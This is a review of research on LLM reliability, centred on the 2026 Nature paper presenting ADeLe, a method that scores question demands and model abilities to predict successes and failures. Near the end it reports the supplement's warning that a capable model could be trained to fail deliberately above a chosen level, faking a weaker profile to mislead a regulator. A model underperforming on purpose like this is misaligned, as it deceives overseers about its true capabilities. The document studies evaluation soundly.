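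Wording still mattered. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compared accuracy on a standard set of instructions with consistency across ten subtly different versions. GPT-5 was the most consistent model, but its score fell by 18.3%. The largest drop was 61.8%, for a very small Qwen3 model. Larger models generally did better, which agrees with the 2024 result on stability.

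Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, reaches a conclusion similar to the *Nature* paper's title, but by a different argument. Larger models begin a response with better knowledge, but their errors build up faster as the response goes on. Part of the analysis covers only models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, so that part may not apply to the largest models.

The decline in avoidance has not continued in all models. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, found that GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined to answer about half the questions. In another of its results, much like the invented example above, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave accurate descriptions 38.8% of the time, but Llama gave false ones 30% of the time and Gemma 58.7%. Llama declined to answer about 31% of the questions and Gemma less than 3%.

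Current leading models differ just as much. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), another test of factual knowledge, reports wrong answers as a share of all responses that aren't fully correct, which is nearly the same ratio the 2024 paper used. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. If the net score is correct answers minus incorrect ones, as its description implies, Fable answers about 22% of the questions wrongly, which is roughly 70% of its failures. By the same calculation, Gemini 4 Carbon is right on about 59% and wrong on only 5%. Developers can therefore build highly capable models that usually decline when they can't answer correctly, though the most accurate model on this test more often gives a wrong answer.

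A model that often declines to answer doesn't necessarily decline when it should. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions on Arctic science, then replaced the correct answer with a wrong one. A model that knew the subject should have abstained far more often the second time. With the correct answer present, abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63%, with ChatGPT Astra's the highest. Removing the correct answer raised the rates by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models. The 2024 study found a similar problem, since models were hardly more likely to avoid harder questions.

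Moros-Daval, one of the 2024 authors, is working on this problem. *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?* (Moros-Daval, 2025) proposes that a model decline to answer when its confidence is below a threshold, much as the 2022 assessor rejected queries, but also takes the difficulty of each question into account. The aim is that on easy questions users get either a correct answer or an admission that the model doesn't know.

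## The 2026 Nature paper on measuring abilities and task demands

Zhou's second first-author paper in *Nature*, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, came out on 1 April 2026, about a year after the preprint. Its method, ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), uses the same scales to score how much of an ability each question demands and how much of it each model has. The 26 authors tested the method on 15 LLMs and could predict a model's successes and failures well on familiar kinds of question, but less well on benchmarks they had left out when building the predictor.

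### Scoring the questions

The scales come from 18 rubrics, which are written instructions for scoring a question from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above.

| Group | What the rubrics cover |
|---|---|
| 11 elemental abilities | Attention and scanning; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial reasoning |
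| 5 areas of knowledge | Everyday life; natural sciences; applied sciences; formal sciences such as mathematics; social sciences and humanities |
| 2 extraneous factors | Atypicality (how unusual the question is); volume (how much work it involves) |

For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. To make the levels on the other scales comparable, the team used a rule of thumb that about one person in 10 can answer a level 2 question, one in 100 a level 3 question, and one in 1,000 a level 4 question.

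One example is the Sally–Anne test, a classic psychology task. Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally isn't looking, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. The team suggests a demand level of 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The extraneous factors make a question harder or easier without changing the abilities it needs. Ten easy sums that count as one question are harder to get right than a single sum, but they need no more quantitative skill, so only the volume score goes up. A question with low atypicality may be easy because the model memorised something similar in training. A nineteenth score, from 0 to 100, measures how hard the answer is to guess, since a model can get some multiple-choice questions right by chance.

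The team started with 21,996 questions from 20 benchmarks. They removed questions that GPT-4o rated as badly flawed and those on which two LLM graders couldn't clearly agree whether GPT-4o's answer was right. GPT-4o then applied each rubric to the remaining 16,108 questions, which produced 289,944 scores. Human annotators took 30 to 60 minutes to score 50 questions on one rubric, so scoring all of them at that rate would have taken people roughly 3,000 to 6,000 hours.

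### From answers to an ability profile

Six of the 15 models came from OpenAI, five were Llama models from Meta, and four were small DeepSeek models trained on the output of the larger DeepSeek-R1. Their overall accuracy ranged from 10.2% for Babbage-002 to 84.3% for o1.

For each ability, the team plotted a model's success rate at each demand level and fitted an S-shaped curve. At each level, they used only questions on which no other demand was higher, so that a hard chemistry question wouldn't count against a model's spatial reasoning. The ability score is the level at which the model succeeds half the time, so a model with a score of 4 gets about half of such level 4 questions right.

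Llama-3.1-405B, for example, scores 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. Its average accuracy on the questions used to calculate that score is 62%. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions to the test would lower the average to below 40%, but the success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would the score of 4.3.

### A worked example

DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B scores 4.5 for quantitative reasoning, 4.3 for logical reasoning and 4.2 for inductive reasoning, which comes under learning and abstraction. The team compared these abilities with the demands of four benchmarks used to test reasoning.

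| Benchmark | Typical reasoning demands | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 2 quantitative, 1 logical, 0 inductive | 90.5% |
| OlymMATH Easy | About 3, with some at 4 | 61.8% |
| GPQA (expert-level science) | About 3, plus high demands for scientific knowledge | 59.1% |
| OlymMATH Hard | About 4, with some at 5 | 13.3% |

The model's ability exceeds what GSM8K demands. If its quantitative reasoning fell to 3, the team would expect little change in its score, but a fall to 1 would lower the score substantially. The demands of OlymMATH Hard are close to the model's limits or beyond them.

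The paper's supplement includes a simple formula for turning such comparisons into a prediction. For each dimension, it converts the gap between ability and demand into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − demand))

One version then takes the geometric mean of the probabilities. With only the three reasoning dimensions, a typical GSM8K question gives 92%, 96% and 99%, which combine to 96%. An OlymMATH Hard question at level 4 on all three gives 62%, 57% and 55%, which combine to 58%. Using only these dimensions therefore ranks the benchmarks correctly but greatly overestimates the model's performance on OlymMATH Hard. The full formula uses all the dimensions, and olympiad problems also require a lot of formal knowledge and careful checking. A model with a slightly better than even chance of meeting each demand can still fail most questions that combine them.

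### Can AI systems reason?

The team attributes the disagreement over whether LLMs can reason partly to researchers using tests with very different demands. Those who say LLMs can reason often cite GSM8K or SVAMP, another set of simple word problems, where most demands are around level 1. Those who say the opposite cite tests like the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, where the proofs have demands of level 4 or 5 and only one model scored above 20%. Both results can be true of the same model, so the team proposes in the supplement to ask how much a model can reason, rather than whether it can.

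Some tests are also hard for reasons other than the reasoning they require. GPQA-Diamond is a harder subset of GPQA, but its questions demand more knowledge and slightly less reasoning than those in the full set, so a high score on it is better evidence of expertise.

The supplement applies the same argument to *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Shojaee and colleagues gave models puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, where the player moves discs between pegs. The models failed once the puzzles were big enough, which many people took as proof that they don't really reason. On the ADeLe scales, adding discs mostly raises volume, while the reasoning demands stay between about 2 and 4. The argument is less convincing here than in the comparison of GSM8K with olympiad problems, because it depends on how the rubrics define reasoning. Someone who thinks reasoning includes keeping track of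 a long plan would give the bigger puzzles a higher reasoning score, and could keep the original conclusion.

### Findings about benchmarks and models

None of the 20 benchmarks cleanly measured what its creators said it measured. The team required a benchmark to cover a wide range of levels on the ability it was meant to test (a mean of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1) and to have a mean below 2 on everything else. MedCalcBench, which is supposed to test medical calculation, varied enough only in its demands for attention and scanning. A set of civil service questions on logical reasoning varied more in the knowledge it required than in the reasoning.

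The team chose the thresholds, and the second one is strict. A chemistry benchmark almost has to demand several abilities, and its users may want it to. But the result is a good reason not to treat an average score on a "reasoning" benchmark as a measure of reasoning.

The models' knowledge scores depended mostly on their size. The reasoning models, o1 and the DeepSeek models, did clearly better on logical and quantitative reasoning, identifying relevant information, and modelling other minds. Gains from size tapered off between the two largest models in each of the Llama and DeepSeek families.

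AlphaGalileo's press release *ADeLe predicts the success of AI* describes one of the surprising gains as "understanding what a user is actually asking". That is looser than the rubric, which covers reasoning about other people's beliefs. The evidence is also limited, since the curve for modelling other minds uses only 343 questions for the OpenAI and Llama models. The reasoning models also had an advantage in the test, with up to 16,384 tokens (pieces of text) per response, compared with 2,000 for the others. The team asked the other models to reason step by step, but some of the gap may come from the higher token limit.

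### How well the scores predict success

The team trained an assessor for each model to predict its results on individual questions. Each was a random forest, as in Zhou's 2022 experiment, but its inputs were the 18 demand levels and the guessability score. The team compared these with two kinds of assessor that worked from the question's text: a random forest that used averaged word embeddings (numbers that represent the meanings of words) and a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

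They used two measures:

- **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the measure on which the 2022 assessor scored about 92%, or 0.92, for telling successes from failures. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.
- **Expected calibration error** measures whether the probabilities are right. The team sorted predictions into ten bands and compared the average prediction in each band with the actual success rate. If an assessor gives 100 questions an 80% chance and the model gets 76 right, the error for that band is 0.04. The overall figure is an average across the bands, weighted by the number of questions in each.

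An assessor needs both good calibration and a high AUROC. One that always predicts a model's average accuracy is well calibrated on familiar questions, but its AUROC is 0.5, so it can't help a user decide which answers to trust.

On familiar tasks, the ADeLe assessor had an average AUROC of 0.84 and a calibration error of 0.01. The fine-tuned Llama ranked questions about equally well but had a calibration error of 0.04. When the team held out whole tasks from training, ADeLe had an AUROC of 0.81, Llama 0.79 and the word embeddings 0.74. When they held out whole benchmarks, ADeLe fell to 0.75, with a calibration error of 0.04, and the other two fell much further.

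The supplement also has results for assessors with simpler inputs, which help to show where the predictive power comes from:

| Input to the assessor | AUROC, familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 demand levels and guessability | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful scores | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o's single rating of difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
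| Atypicality, volume and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

For the third row, the team asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. Their claim that ADeLe beats such alternatives "by a large margin" is fair for familiar tasks. But on new benchmarks, which matter most to someone with a new use for a model, ADeLe's 18 rubrics score only 0.05 higher than this single rating. The predicted probabilities improve more, with a calibration error of 0.04 instead of 0.09.

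Microsoft reports "approximately 88% accuracy" in predicting the performance of models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B on new tasks. The main text of the *Nature* paper has no such accuracy figure. It gives an AUROC of 0.882 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which Microsoft probably mislabelled as accuracy. The difference matters because accuracy can be high without any predictive skill. Someone who predicted that o1 would get every question right would be correct 84.3% of the time.

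Training the ADeLe assessor took about four seconds per model on a laptop processor, while fine-tuning Llama took around 300 hours on a graphics processor. But before the assessor can be used on a new question, an LLM must apply 18 rubrics to the question, one at a time, with written reasoning for each. For a short question, that could easily cost more than running the model and checking the answer. The supplement addresses this concern by stating that LLMs are rapidly getting cheaper. ADeLe may be most useful for studying a whole category of work in advance, or where a wrong answer would have serious consequences.

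### Objections and replies

**GPT-4o had too many roles.** It scored the demands, helped to remove bad questions and graded answers. It was also one of the 15 models tested, and the most predictable of them, which looks suspicious. To check the scoring, five authors, including Zhou, applied the rubrics to 900 questions, with three people scoring each. Their agreement index is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when their scores vary as much as random ones. Agreement among the humans averaged 0.83. They then discussed their larger disagreements to reach a consensus, and GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86.

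These raters were not independent, since they were testing their own team's rubrics. The results hardly changed when DeepSeek-V3 did the scoring, which is a better reply. The AUROC was 0.84 on familiar tasks and 0.74 on new benchmarks, and GPT-4o was still the most predictable model. But changing the scorer doesn't correct for the team's filtering, which removed questions when the graders were unsure about GPT-4o's answers and may have made GPT-4o look more predictable than it is.

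**The dimensions overlap.** Questions that demand abstraction usually demand critical thinking and logical reasoning too, with correlations above 0.8 in two cases. The team replies that the overlap reflects their choice of benchmarks, and that one can imagine questions that need one ability without the other. That justifies separate rubrics, but it doesn't make the ability scores independent of the test. In the *Nature* paper, the team presents the scores as unaffected by the choice of benchmarks, but they acknowledge in the supplement that their method for isolating each ability depends on how demands correlate in this set of questions. Adding more copies of hard questions wouldn't change a score, but adding questions with a different mix of demands might.

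**The 18 demands may be too many, or the wrong ones.** Six scores predict almost as well as all 19 (the 18 demands and guessability). The team answers that the best few scores differ between model families, and that a list chosen to fit 2023 models might have left out reasoning abilities that became informative later. This is a good argument for a long list, but not for these particular 18 demands. The team calls the list a catalogue and expects to add to it.

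**Level 4 may not be twice as demanding as level 2, as the authors intend.** They base that ratio on the rule of thumb about how many people could answer, which they haven't yet checked on people. Scores above 5 are especially uncertain because the set has few good questions at that level. The fitted curve also assumes that every model's success rate falls to zero at level 20, and this imaginary data point gets as much weight as all the real data combined.

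**The tests are narrow and the models are old.** All the questions are English text, and the rubrics don't cover navigation, images or robotics. Much stronger models have since replaced all 15 that were tested. o1 succeeded on many level 5 questions, so testing today's best models would probably require new levels at the top of the scale. Microsoft's article mentions GPT-5 as a reasoning model with measurable gains, but GPT-5 wasn't part of the study.

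The supplement also describes the risk that a developer could use the public rubrics to train a capable model to fail on questions above a chosen level. This would produce a believable profile of a weaker model and might mislead a regulator.

### Who did what

ADeLe builds on work from before Zhou joined the field. In 2021, Tolan and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo and Martínez-Plumed, published rubrics for deciding which of 14 abilities a task needed. The ADeLe team adapted seven of these abilities, split some of them up, added the knowledge and extraneous scales, and replaced yes-or-no answers with levels. Moros-Daval, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo had also used an LLM to score demands in a smaller 2024 study. According to the supplement, ADeLe scales up the approaches used in that study and in Zhou's paper on constructive dialogue.

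Zhou's contribution is clearest in the scoring of the 900 questions and in the author order. Zhou is one of three corresponding authors, with Hernández-Orallo and Xie, while the preprint listed only Hernández-Orallo as corresponding author. This suggests that Zhou had a larger share of responsibility for the final version, but it doesn't show who designed the rubrics or who ran each experiment.

Zhou probably co-wrote Microsoft's article about the paper, since its byline lists a former research assistant and an assistant managing director, which fits Zhou and Xie. On the reasoning debate, the article takes the position that "AI systems can reason, but only up to a point". It also proposes using ADeLe in policymaking and security audits, and extending it to systems that handle images or control robots.

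### Uses and extensions

*Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reviews the preprint as a possible explanation of why models that can do advanced mathematics struggle with long games such as Pokémon. Its author thanks Zhou and Schellaert for comments that significantly improved the draft, so the assessment isn't fully independent.

The *Nature* paper suggests several practical uses. A company could send each query to the model most likely to answer it, or to a person if no model is likely to succeed. Red-teamers could concentrate on a model's weakest abilities. The team expects evaluating agents to require new scales and better automatic grading, because a long series of actions is harder to judge than a single answer. They also want to measure propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. Propensities would need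 a different kind of scale, because more of an ability is normally better, but a model can be too cautious as well as too reckless. Hernández-Orallo has given talks on both propensities and ADeLe.
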